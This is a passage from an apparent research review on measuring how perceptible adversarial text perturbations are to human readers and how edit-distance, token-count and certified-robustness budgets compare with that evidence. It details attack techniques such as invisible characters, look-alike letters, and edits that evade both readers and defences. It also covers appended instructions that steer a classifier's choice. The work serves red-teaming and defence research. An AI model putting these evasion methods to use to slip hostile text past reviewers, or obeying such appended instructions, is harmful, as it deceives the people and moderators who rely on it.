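The best predictor scored 0.91, but a program that called every word legible would score 0.68. On words with more than 40 percent of their letters replaced, where the decision is harder, the predictor's score fell to 0.73.

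The simplest predictor matters more for setting budgets. Seth and colleagues fitted a regression that used only the number of changed letters and each replacement's rank in the list of visual neighbours. It agreed with the researchers' judgements of legibility 56.7 percent of the time. Against the workers' labels, a regression of this kind was right for 68 percent of words, compared with 51 percent for always answering "legible" and 87 percent for the best predictor. The number of replaced letters therefore helps predict legibility, but much less than the shapes do.

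LEGIT can't show how much text can change before readers notice. Its workers judged words that were often plainly altered, and "he11o" would count as legible because everyone can read it. Seth and colleagues describe most text perturbations as perceptible. Their workers also saw each word alone and in a single font, so the data probably underestimate how much alteration people can read through in a full sentence, where context helps them guess a damaged word. Context doesn't make a strange symbol look more normal, though. A red team could use the predictor to discard unreadable text, but would still need to test which of the remaining changes readers notice.

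A change that readers notice can have little effect on the model. Seth and colleagues found that simple accents barely affected a BERT-based toxicity classifier, because BERT's tokenizer removed nearly all of them. Readers would have seen an obviously altered comment while the model received an almost normal one, the reverse of what happens with a Cyrillic о.

In the homework study, Alexander and colleagues treat readable changes as unnoticeable. They picked replacement characters that they themselves found easy to read, and described the changes as "not noticeable to human eyes". They did not show the altered problems to other readers. A student can recognise an unusual 7 as a 7 and still see that it doesn't match the other digits. She can then type an ordinary 7 in its place, and the chatbot will receive the problem she sees on the page.

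## What readers say when shown the output of text attacks

Attack software usually changes several words in a text, choosing those that most affect the model's output. In the two surveys that asked readers to choose between "human" and "computer-altered", readers chose "computer-altered" for nearly three in five of the altered texts and about one in five of the originals.

### How often readers suspect an altered text

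Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest survey. They took film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and customer reviews from Yelp, none longer than 50 words, and altered them with nine attacks that replace whole words. They recruited 378 participants through LinkedIn, university networks and Prolific, a paid survey platform. Each participant read five altered and five original reviews in random order, and never saw two versions of the same review. The instructions explained that "computer-altered" meant a program had replaced some of the words. Participants labeled 60.33 percent of the altered reviews and 21.43 percent of the originals as computer-altered.

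Morris and colleagues had obtained nearly the same result from a much smaller set of texts. They altered 100 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, and collected ten answers for each altered sentence and each original. Crowd workers called the altered sentences computer-altered 57.0 percent of the time and the originals 18.6 percent of the time. If half the texts were altered, readers in either survey would be right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

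A third survey found far less suspicion. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) asked crowd workers to rate texts from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The texts were 603 originals from Rotten Tomatoes and four altered versions of each. Workers gave a 4 or 5 to 27 percent of the altered texts and 17 percent of the originals. They gave those ratings to only 21 percent of the texts altered by TextFooler, although Morris and colleagues had used the same attack on reviews from the same site.

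Reluctance to accuse can't explain this gap, because the originals drew about as much suspicion in both surveys. The raters in the later survey were worse at telling the two kinds of text apart, and they also disagreed with each other. For 315 texts with three ratings each, Tonni and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance from the middle rating:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |\tilde{k}_i - k_{ci}|$$

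Here $k_{ci}$ is the rating that worker $c$ gave text $i$, and $\tilde{k}_i$ is the median of the text's three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 lie 1, 0 and 2 points from the median, so $\delta_i$ is 1. The average $\delta_i$ over all the texts was 0.61. Ratings drawn at random from the overall distribution would have given about 0.70, so the workers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Three native speakers whom the researchers recruited among their colleagues disagreed just as much, so careless crowd work doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

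Tonni and colleagues try to reconcile their result with that of the earlier, larger survey by counting every rating above 1 as suspicion. This raises the figure for altered texts to 71 percent, which they consider closer to the earlier survey's 60 percent. But the same rule makes 61 percent of the originals suspicious, so the two surveys' results still differ on how well readers can tell altered texts from originals.

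### Finding the altered words

A reader may suspect a text without knowing which words were changed. When Dyrmishi's participants called a text computer-altered, they also marked the words they thought the program had changed, and they found 45.28 percent of the altered words. This figure excludes the altered texts they took for human writing, where they marked nothing. If those texts count as complete misses, readers found roughly 27 percent of all altered words.

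In a separate task, participants saw four more altered texts, were told how many words the attack had changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many. They found 52.38 percent of the changed words. Random picks would have found about 23 percent, which is the share of words the attacks had changed in these texts, by a rough calculation from the published counts.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tested an attack that mostly changes letters. Their 297 crowd workers labelled film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and marked any "suspicious words or inappropriate expression". Workers labelled 95.5 percent of the unaltered texts correctly and gave 94.9 percent of the altered texts the original label. They found 30.1 percent of the errors the attack introduced and 38.0 percent of the errors already in the texts.

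Workers most easily found spaces inserted into words, as in "f oolish", followed by substituted characters. Almost all the substitutions they found were zeros in place of the letter o, and they seldom found a digit one in place of an l. Whole-word replacements were the hardest to find.

The instruction to mark inappropriate expressions may have inflated the 30.1 percent. The attack alters the words that most influence the model, which in a toxic comment are often the insults. A worker who marked "id1ot" might have been objecting to the insult rather than the digit. Li and colleagues also don't report how many correct words the workers marked.

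These results complicate the common assumption that readers notice letter changes more easily than word replacements. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out letter-changing attacks because they considered them easy to detect. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, also argue that people are likely to recognise letter changes, which often produce invalid words. They report that their own word replacements, such as "regrettably" for "unfortunately", are hard to recognise. In the ratings that Tonni and colleagues collected, an attack that makes typos averaged 2.55, which was worse than TextFooler at 2.24 but better than BAE at 2.68. TextFooler and BAE both replace whole words, so the choice of replacement word evidently matters too.

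### What makes readers suspicious

Dyrmishi's participants suspected more texts as the share of altered words rose, but they still found the same share of those words and gave the same share of texts their original label. These results are compatible because a single odd word can raise suspicion, and a text with more altered words gives readers more chances to spot one.

Participants suspected altered texts more often when they found the meaning unclear. They rated the clarity of each text from 1 to 4, and altered texts averaged 2.60 against 3.44 for originals. They suspected 86.8 percent of the altered texts they rated 1, but only 25.5 percent of those they rated 4, which is close to the rate for originals. However, the same person gave both answers, so someone who already suspected a text may have given it a lower clarity rating.

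Readers probably suspected altered texts more often when they found them ungrammatical, though Dyrmishi and colleagues report the opposite. They say that readers reported errors more often in altered texts they took for human writing than in those they suspected, and conclude that grammar errors don't make a text seem less natural. They probably misread their own table, which gives the share of altered texts that readers called computer-altered, by their answer to the grammar question: 44.6 percent for "Yes", 73.0 percent for "No" and 63.6 percent for "Not sure". The researchers treat "Yes" as meaning that the text contains errors, but the questionnaire asked, "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "Yes" should mean that the text has no errors. Readers would then have suspected 73 percent of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45 percent of those they found grammatical.

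A reversal would also explain two other odd results in the paper. When participants read altered texts alone, CLARE's reportedly had grammar errors most often (53.8 percent of texts) and BERT-Attack's least often (23.7 percent). When participants compared altered texts with the originals, CLARE had added the fewest errors (16.4 percent) and BERT-Attack the most (55.4 percent). Across all nine attacks, the two measures have a correlation of −0.91. They would agree if the first measure actually counts grammatically correct texts. The paper also reports that readers found fewer errors as the attacks replaced more words, while grammar-checking software found more. A reversal would remove this conflict too. Checking the individual answers, which are public, could settle the question, but the printed tables already give red teams good reason not to treat grammar errors as harmless.

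Tonni, Faustini and Dras looked for other causes in a later study, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025). They picked three kinds of change that seemed especially odd in TextFooler's output:

- changed names, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain"
- wrong word forms, such as "technician salesperson" for "technical salesperson"
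- foreign words, such as the French "lois" for "bill"

Crowd workers saw 1,800 customer reviews from Trustpilot beside their altered versions, with the changed words in colour, and rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Of the three kinds of change, only changed names predicted a higher rating, by about 0.3 points. Together, the three kinds explained less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Foreign words appeared in only 22 of the texts, too few for a fair test.

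This measure, which the researchers call *adversarial closeness*, shows how much more harshly people judge a text when they can see the original. On a set of film reviews rated both ways, workers gave 21 percent of TextFooler's texts a 4 or 5 for suspicion, but 34 percent a 4 or 5 for difference from the original. The measure doesn't show what readers would notice, because the colours pointed out every change. A moderator, like the workers who rated suspicion, has no original for comparison.

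### Texts that no longer keep their label

Dyrmishi's participants gave 71.86 percent of the altered reviews their original label, positive or negative, compared with 88.78 percent of the unaltered ones. The rate for altered reviews varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Called computer-altered | Given the original label | Clarity (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% | 2.88 |
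| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 2.34 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.40 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% | 2.26 |
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% | 3.06 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.72 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 86.8% | 2.71 |
| IGA | 59.1% | 87.5% | 2.70 |
| None (originals) | 21.4% | 88.8% | 3.44 |

BAE and CLARE were among the three least suspicious attacks, but readers gave their texts the original label only slightly more often than chance. Both use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. A word can fit and still reverse a review's judgment, as when "clever" replaces "dull" in "a dull film". If readers agree that the altered review is positive, a model that labels it positive is correct. A red team that selected attacks only for low suspicion could therefore count correct answers as model failures.

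FGA, a faster version of an earlier genetic-search attack, did well on both measures. But FGA and IGA change at most 20 percent of the words, while the survey's texts from the other attacks had up to 40 percent changed. The lower cap gave FGA an advantage, though readers still suspected IGA's texts 59 percent of the time under the same cap.

People also find these replacements difficult to make. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to fool a classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews without changing the meaning or breaking the grammar. The workers succeeded on about half the reviews, but other readers gave only 58 percent of those successes their original label. For the four attack programs in the study, the figure was 82 to 93 percent. Among the successful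 texts that kept their label, those altered by people seemed no more natural than those altered by the programs.

### Grammar checkers and similarity scores as substitutes for readers

Surveys cost money, so researchers often use software to judge whether a perturbation is acceptable. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found errors in 17.7 percent of Dyrmishi's altered texts. Participants who compared altered texts with the originals said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6 percent of them. This comparison does not depend on the question the researchers seem to have misread.

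A count of errors also doesn't measure how strange each one is. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler and another attack, and found that several kinds of error were at least ten times as common as in the originals. Cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. Native speakers rarely make this mistake, so one instance might raise more suspicion than several missing commas.

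The checker can also rank attacks in the wrong order. By its count, 92.4 percent of BAE's texts in the study by Mozes and colleagues had more errors than the originals, compared with 56.5 percent of TextFooler's. But when readers rated naturalness from 1 to 5, BAE's successful texts that kept their label scored 0.20 points below the originals, while TextFooler's scored 0.67 below. BAE had replaced 4.0 percent of the words in these texts and TextFooler 8.4 percent, which may be why readers rated BAE's closer to the originals.

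Similarity scores are also poor predictors of how suspicious readers find a text. Tonni and colleagues compared their suspicion ratings with eleven measures of how closely each altered text matched its original. Some count shared words or phrases, and others use neural networks to compare meaning. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, whereas a useful measure would have had a strongly negative correlation with suspicion. The raters saw only one text from each pair, so they could not make the comparison that the scores are based on.

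The researchers also trained software to predict the ratings directly. Their best predictor combined a language model's analysis of the text with 322 other measurements, including the share of words changed, two grammar checks and a rating by GPT-4, a 2023 model. Its predictions correlated with the readers' ratings at 0.515, accounting for about a quarter of their variation. It did much better than any similarity score, but not well enough to replace readers. The raters agreed so little that no predictor could closely match their individual answers.

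### Whether stricter rules make attacks less suspicious

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler could still fool a model if its changes had to satisfy human judges. They asked people which word swaps and altered passages preserved the meaning, and used their answers to set the limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any change that introduced an error LanguageTool flagged.

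Readers' accuracy in recognising the altered texts then fell from 69.2 to 58.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give. But the attack succeeded on only 10.6 percent of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, down from 86.6 percent. Across five collections of text, its success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points.

The limit on word similarity caused most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Removing that limit raised the success rate on the film reviews from 10.6 to 52.9 percent, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6 percent. The stricter attack also changed fewer words, 11.1 percent instead of 18.9, so the drop in readers' accuracy could come from closer synonyms, fewer changes, or both.

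Tonni and colleagues built their suspicion predictor into TextFooler and made the attack reject versions with a predicted rating above 2.5. They chose 23 texts that had originally scored badly and asked five people per text which version looked human-written. The majority picked the new version for 18 of the 23 texts, which would be unlikely by chance. The average suspicion rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26. The rule seems to help with the worst texts, though 23 selected pairs can't show how much it would help overall.

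The evidence is weaker for the rules in the closeness study, which barred changed names, wrong word forms and foreign words. Tonni and colleagues applied them to the 449 Trustpilot texts that had been rated 4 or 5 for difference from the original, and 247 of the new versions got a better, lower rating. But a text with an unusually bad rating tends to get a better one the second time even if it hasn't changed, especially when raters disagree this much. If the ratings had been pure noise, about 75 percent of the texts rated 4 would have received a lower rating the second time. Only 52 percent did, so the ratings were not pure noise. But without a group of unchanged texts rated twice, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rules.

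The researchers also report that the average rating for all 1,800 texts improved from 2.82 to 2.54, but it could only improve because they kept a new version only if it scored better. The published counts are also inconsistent, with one table showing 114 texts moving to the best rating and another showing only 20 more texts with that rating than before.

### How the surveys differ from a reviewer's work

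Most features of these surveys push the detection rate above what a working reviewer would achieve, but a few push it down.

| Feature | Likely effect on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| Readers know that a program may have altered the text | Too high |
| Half the texts or more are altered | Too high, with more false alarms too |
| Attacks replace many words in a short text | Too high for small perturbations |
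| Readers flag about a fifth of the originals | Too high for a reviewer who must flag far fewer |
| Readers have nothing to lose if they miss an attack | Too low |
| The originals are informal reviews, often without capitals | Too low for contracts or edited articles |
| Readers can object only by blaming a computer | Too low for changes that look like human typos |

Tonni and colleagues tested whether telling raters to expect altered texts changes their ratings. In their main survey, they did not tell raters that four in five texts were altered. When they told a second group that most of the texts were altered, the share of altered texts rated 4 or 5 rose from 27 to 31 percent, and the share of originals with those ratings rose from 17 to 26 percent. The second group saw only 151 originals, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the warning seems to have made raters more likely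 to suspect any text without making them better at telling altered texts from originals.

The size of the perturbations matters at least as much. In the main part of Dyrmishi's survey, about 63 percent of the judgements on altered texts were about texts with more than a fifth of their words replaced, and only 7 percent were about texts with 5 percent or fewer replaced. The 60 percent detection rate therefore mostly reflects heavy alteration, and it may not apply when a red team changes two words in a 50-word message.

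The naturalness ratings that Mozes and colleagues collected are a better guide to how readers respond to light alteration. The four attacks had replaced an average of 4 to 8 percent of the words in the successful texts that kept their label. Readers rated these texts at most 0.67 points lower than the originals on a five-point scale, and they rated one attack's texts slightly higher. They judged only how natural each review seemed, so the ratings don't show how often readers would detect an alteration.

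A reviewer also can't afford to flag a fifth of all ordinary messages. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, gives a rough idea of what would happen if she flagged fewer. It assumes that each text strikes the reader as more or less odd, and that she flags every text above some cutoff. If oddness follows a normal curve of the same width for altered and original texts, the distance between the centres of the two curves is

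$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Dyrmishi's figures give 0.26 − (−0.79), or 1.05. A reader with the same ability who flagged only 5 percent of the originals would catch about 28 percent of the altered texts. At 1 percent she would catch about 10 percent. The calculation treats 378 people as one reader, so it can't predict any individual's performance. It does show that even heavily altered texts could often get past a reviewer who is careful not to accuse innocent writers.

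Some reviewers might do better than these participants. A lawyer reading a contract expects polished prose and has a strong reason to catch mistakes, unlike someone paid a few cents to judge a film review. Language skill seems to matter less than one might expect. Dyrmishi's native speakers suspected 57.0 percent of the altered texts, while people with professional proficiency suspected 64.6 percent. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates for the two groups, so the non-native speakers may only have been more suspicious of all texts, altered or not.

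The surveys also provide little evidence about perturbations other than word replacement. Only two included changes to letters, and none tested text that a language model had entirely rewritten. The attacks date from 2021 or earlier and mostly swap one word at a time, which produces phrases such as "synthetic awaited" for "artificial suspense". Current language models can rephrase an entire sentence fluently, and readers would probably suspect the result less often.

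## Edit-distance and token-count budgets set against the reader evidence

Two surveys found very different rates at which readers suspect TextFooler's output, whereas the Levenshtein distance between two strings is the same whichever program computes it. Raina and Gales say that researchers use such proxies because asking people is inefficient and expensive. A count takes almost no compute, so an attack can check it after every trial change, and readers can compare results across papers.

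Edit counts also partly predict how readers respond. Dyrmishi's participants suspected more texts as the share of altered words rose, and the number of replaced letters predicted legibility in LEGIT somewhat better than guessing.

Counting also makes proofs possible. Such a proof, usually called a *certificate*, covers every text within the budget, whether or not an attack would find it. A failed attack doesn't show that every text within the budget is harmless, as Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They rescaled the confidence of a film-review classifier so that it was nearly certain of every answer, without changing any of the answers. Its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20 to 66 percent, although the damaging texts still existed, because the attack chooses its changes by their effect on the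 confidence, which now barely moved.

### A certificate for one or two edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify small convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. Their method, LipsLev, starts from the margin $g(S)$, the winning class's score for text $S$ minus another class's score. If one edit can change the margin by at most $G$, then $k$ edits can change it by at most $kG$. The winning class therefore stays ahead of the other for

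$$k^\star = \left\lfloor \frac{g(S)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.6 and $G = 1$, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6. If there are several other classes, the smallest $k^\star$ counts.

To find $G$, the researchers follow an edit through the network. The first layer turns each character into a vector. An insertion adds one vector, a deletion removes one, and a substitution exchanges one for another, so they take the largest change that any of these can cause, $M(E)$. Next, a filter slides along the text and combines ten neighbouring characters at a time (five for film reviews). An altered character falls inside up to ten of these windows, so they add up the filter's strength at all ten places, $M(K)$. Finally the network sums the results over the whole text and weights the sum differently for each class. For classes $y$ and $\hat{y}$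 with weights $w_y$ and $w_{\hat{y}}$,

$$G = \|w_y - w_{\hat{y}}\| \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E)$$

If a character change has size at most 0.5, the filter multiplies it by at most 4, and the last step multiplies it by at most 0.5, then $G$ is 1.

$G$ is far too large for ordinary networks. The researchers trained one network in the usual way, and it classified 87 percent of film reviews correctly, but the method could not certify any of them. They therefore divide each layer's output by its limit during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. This lowered accuracy to 67 percent in the same comparison.

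On a collection of news items, the best network chose the right topic for 74.8 percent. LipsLev certified 38.8 percent of the items as safe against any one edit and 13.9 percent as safe against any two. Trying every possible single edit showed that 62.1 percent were safe against one, so LipsLev missed more than a third of those. However, it took about a hundredth of a second per item, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds.

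The certificate for one edit does not cover "probelm", which is two edits from "problem". It also covers only characters that occur in the dataset, so it excludes a Cyrillic о, one edit from the Latin o, unless the dataset contains that letter. The method does not work for tokenizers or for Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

### A certificate for whole words

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) can certify Transformers because it uses only the model's outputs. It deletes most of the words in a text at random, has the model classify what remains, repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote on the label.

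Suppose that an attacker has replaced $r$ words and that each word disappears with probability $p$. With probability $p^r$ all the replaced words disappear, and what remains is exactly what could have remained of the original. The attacker can therefore raise or lower any class's share of the vote by at most $1 - p^r$. If the winner has share $\mu_1$ and the runner-up $\mu_2$, the winner stays ahead as long as

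$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 > 2\,(1 - p^r)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and shares of 98 and 2 percent, the left side is 0.96. The right side is 0.94 for six words and 1.04 for seven, so the certificate covers up to six words. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when some of the edits are insertions or deletions. Because they estimate the shares from a sample, each certificate holds with 95 percent confidence.

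On emails averaging 228 words, the median certificate covered six edits, and accuracy was 97.8 percent, compared with 98.0 percent for the unprotected model. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increased the average number of certified edits by more than half, mainly by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on the CERT-ED certificate to produce an approximate one that needs less computation.

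CERT-ED counts edits in whole words, so its six edits aren't comparable with LipsLev's two. Changing "problem" to "problxm", an obvious misspelling, counts as one edit. So does inserting dozens of invisible characters into "problem", or replacing "not" with "now".

That last case is a problem for every such proof. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives the example "Tom testified against John. Tom refused to turn on his friend." The second sentence contradicts the first. Changing the second "Tom" to "Tim", a one-letter edit, probably removes the contradiction. A model with a certificate for one edit must give both versions the same answer, so if the correct label has changed, the certificate guarantees a mistake on one of them. Huang and colleagues concede in the AdaptDel paper that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

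### An attack with an edit budget

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack limited to 10 character edits, or 20 in longer news texts. At each step, Charmer makes the most damaging edit it has tried, and it stops when the model's answer changes. Against BERT, it succeeded on every film review, with an average of 1.5 edits. Against Llama 2, a 2023 chat model, a faster version succeeded on 95 percent of the reviews, with an average of 2.6 edits.

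The Charmer attack keeps Levenshtein distance low, on the reasoning that this makes the altered text hard to detect. It was also tested under rules closer to what is known about readers, which required it to leave the first and last letters of a word alone, skip words of fewer than four characters, change each word only once and use only lowercase English letters. Its success against BERT fell only from 100 to 97 percent, and the average number of edits rose to 1.9. A red team can therefore avoid the edges of words, where swaps slow readers most, and still succeed almost as often against an undefended model.

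Against a defence that treats similar spellings as the same word, those rules cut Charmer's success rate from 100 to 1 percent. Allowing first-letter changes again, while keeping the other rules, raised it to 89 percent. The defence had worked largely because the rules barred first-letter changes, which any attacker can make and would have reason to avoid only if worried that a reviewer might notice them.

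### Edit counts beside reader measurements

The table lists Levenshtein distances alongside results from the reading and proofreading experiments. The last two changes have no reader measurements, but the problem with the edit count is clear from the text itself.

| Change | Levenshtein distance | Result with readers | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probelm" for "problem" | 2 | Reading speed fell by 11% | Reading cost |
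| "problme" for "problem" | 2 | Reading speed fell by 26% | Reading cost |
| "rpoblem" for "problem" | 2 | Reading speed fell by 36% | Reading cost |
| Strings like "gadren" for "garden" | 2 | Rejected as words 84–89% of the time | Noticing |
| Strings like "gatsen" for "garden" | 2 | Rejected as words 98–99% of the time | Noticing |
| "conferm" for "confirm" | 1 | About 71% of such errors caught | Noticing |
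| "off the the swing" | 4 | 46% noticed | Noticing |
| "off swing", without "the" | 4 | 67% noticed | Noticing |
| "the swing swing" | 6 | About 90% noticed | Noticing |
| "now safe" for "not safe" | 1 | None; the meaning is reversed | Neither |
| "123" followed by 97 invisible characters | 97 | None; the display is unchanged | Neither |

The three swaps in "problem" have the same edit distance, but in Rayner's experiment they slowed reading by very different amounts. Those differences don't show which swap readers would notice most often.

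The evidence on what readers notice is stronger where a single experiment compared two changes at the same edit distance, such as "gadren" and "gatsen", or a missing "the" and a repeated one. Rates from different experiments aren't comparable because the tasks were so different.

Damerau–Levenshtein distance fixes part of this. It puts "gadren" at distance 1 and "gatsen" at 2, so the error people notice more gets the larger distance. But it puts all three swaps in "problem" at distance 1, and it still puts the two errors with "the" at 4.

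Counting changed words can be just as misleading. *LBA* (2026) reports on a word-replacement attack. It presents an altered text that fooled a Llama chat model as an example of superior similarity and fluency. The attack changed only two words, "notch" to "buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious", but few readers would miss the first change.

### Token counts

A token count depends on the model's vocabulary, which a reviewer never sees. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows how a tokenizer splits three misspellings of "development", and *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives a similar example for "young". The last count in the table is schematic because token counts vary between tokenizers.

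| Change | Levenshtein distance | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "develpoment" | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| "develfopment" | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "develoment" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "youneg" for "young" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "weak" for "week" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One invisible character inside "problem" | 1 | 1 | 3 (schematic) |

If a budget counts token edits, changing "development" to "develpoment" takes four (one replacement and three insertions), while replacing another common word with "weak" takes one. A budget of three would forbid a letter swap that readers can easily overlook but allow any common word to replace any other.

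The 97 invisible characters after "123" look the same on screen whatever the tokenizer, but the number of tokens they add varies. They add none if the tokenizer discards them and 97 if it has a token for each. If it falls back on bytes, they could add 291, because a typical invisible character takes three bytes.

The order of difficulty for tokenizers may even be the reverse of that for readers. Replaced letters disrupt readers more than swapped ones, but *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) found that reordering letters lengthened token sequences slightly more than other letter noise did. This difference, though small, is evidence against using token counts as a proxy for difficulty for readers. Altıntaş and colleagues also observed that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable, since one wrong letter breaks a whole-word token into unfamiliar pieces.

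Token counts may be a better guide to how much an edit disrupts the model. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several options, such as a category for a support ticket. When an invisible character was added after every character, one version of Laya got 72 percent of its previously correct answers wrong. Across the paper's character edits, this error rate rose with the increase in token count. Laya reads at most 512 tokens, so some of the errors may come from text that no longer fits.

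### Budgets on added text

A token budget limits how much text an attacker can append, but it can't make the addition imperceptible, because readers can see every ordinary word of it.

A reviewer's reaction to added text depends on its content. Khan and P appended neutral boilerplate, such as a notice that a mailing address had not changed, and two versions of Laya lost between 16 and 22 percent of their right answers. They also appended instructions to choose a particular option, and the models chose it on 24 to 59 percent of the items, depending on the version and the wording. A reviewer would see both additions. She has no reason to stop an email because of a dull footer, but an order to ignore earlier instructions reveals the attack, even if it is much shorter.

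Very short additions can also work. Adding only an option's name to the end of the text made the released version of Laya choose that option on 22 percent of items, while adding an unrelated word did so on 2 percent. The items are synthetic and all the models share one design, so the rates may not carry over to chatbots. The comparison still shows that two one-word additions can differ greatly in effect.

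None of the reader experiments tested additions like these. The closest evidence comes from repeated words, where again the choice of word mattered more than the number of words added. Longer additions should be judged by whether they make readers suspicious, since a reviewer without the original can't tell that a sensible sentence is new.

### What is hard for models and what is hard for readers

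Recent models can handle much of the altered text that people can read, but they process it differently. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled long words inside passages, as in "relatinioshp", and gave the passages to three Llama models from 2024. They compared each model's internal representation of the scrambled word with that of the original, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. In the last layer, the score was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were.

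Blanking out the rest of the sentence made little difference to these scores, but human readers use the surrounding words when a word is badly damaged. A heavily scrambled word in a predictable sentence may therefore be easier for a person to recognize than for the model. However, the scores measure the models' representations, not whether the models answered correctly.

The damage also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested open models at typo rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent. When Qwen models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy hardly changed at the 10 percent rate. On mathematical word problems, it fell from about 40 percent to about 27 percent at the highest rate. A misspelling that looks the same to a reader can thus lower accuracy in one prompt but not in another.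 Larger models did better but also lost accuracy. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably lose less.

Training can change the ranking as well. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) trained versions of BERT from scratch on normal and on scrambled Wikipedia text and found that scrambling did less harm than expected. One likely reason is that few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is lost. "Form" and "from" do, but such pairs tend to occur in different contexts.

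Models and readers can differ widely in how they handle look-alike characters. Alexander and colleagues report that popular chatbots recognise many of these characters and silently read the ordinary ones instead, but most failed to identify an unusual form of the digit 7 that the researchers found quite easy to read. A reader would not see Laya's invisible characters, but the model lost most of its right answers with them.

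### Two kinds of error

An edit budget therefore allows changes that readers catch and excludes changes that they can't see. A budget of two edits, for example, allows "conferm" and "gatsen", which most readers catch, but forbids three invisible characters.

No other budget would avoid both errors. A budget of one edit still allows "conferm". Allowing the 97 invisible characters would require a budget of 97, which would also let an attacker replace the 25-character sentence "The problem is still open" with any other sentence of up to 97 characters.

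Because the budget admits visible changes, a red team may report successful attacks that a reviewer would have stopped. The budget also excludes invisible changes that take more than ten edits, so the team may call a model safe within ten edits when a text that looks untouched would defeat it. A certificate for two character edits likewise doesn't cover invisible changes that take more than two.

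Removing invisible characters and converting confusable ones before counting would reduce the second error, since a text that looks identical would then be at or near distance zero. The first error would remain, because "gadren" and "gatsen" contain only ordinary letters and would both still be two edits from "garden".

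## Setting a limit from reviewers' detection rates

A red team can also limit how often reviewers detect the edits, instead of how many edits there are. It shows altered and unaltered texts to people who do the reviewers' job, and accepts a kind of perturbation only if they flag the altered texts at most, say, 5 percentage points more often than the unaltered ones. This limit would allow the 97 invisible characters and probably exclude "gatsen". Applying it requires an experiment, though, and the result holds only under that experiment's conditions.

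### Choosing the conditions

The team has to choose the readers, their task, the display, the time per text and the share of altered texts. A social media company might test its own moderators on their usual screen, with ten seconds per post. A law firm would need to test lawyers on contracts and give them several hours. Asking "Has anyone tampered with this text?" measures suspicion rather than noticing, which is measured by the instruction "Mark anything that looks wrong." Each text should be shown in its original and altered versions, but no reader should see both, so that the subject of the texts can't explain why one version is flagged more often.

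The hardest choice is what share of the test texts to alter, because attacks are rare in real queues and a realistic test would consist almost entirely of clean texts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search pictures for a target. Laboratories typically put a target in half the pictures. When targets become rare, people can miss 30 or 40 percent of them, up from 10 percent. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other things changes little.

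In studies of road hazards and of blood cells, people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right. A moderator seldom learns that she missed an attack, so giving her feedback after every post in a test could make her more reluctant to report attacks than she is at work.

### Why unaltered texts set the baseline

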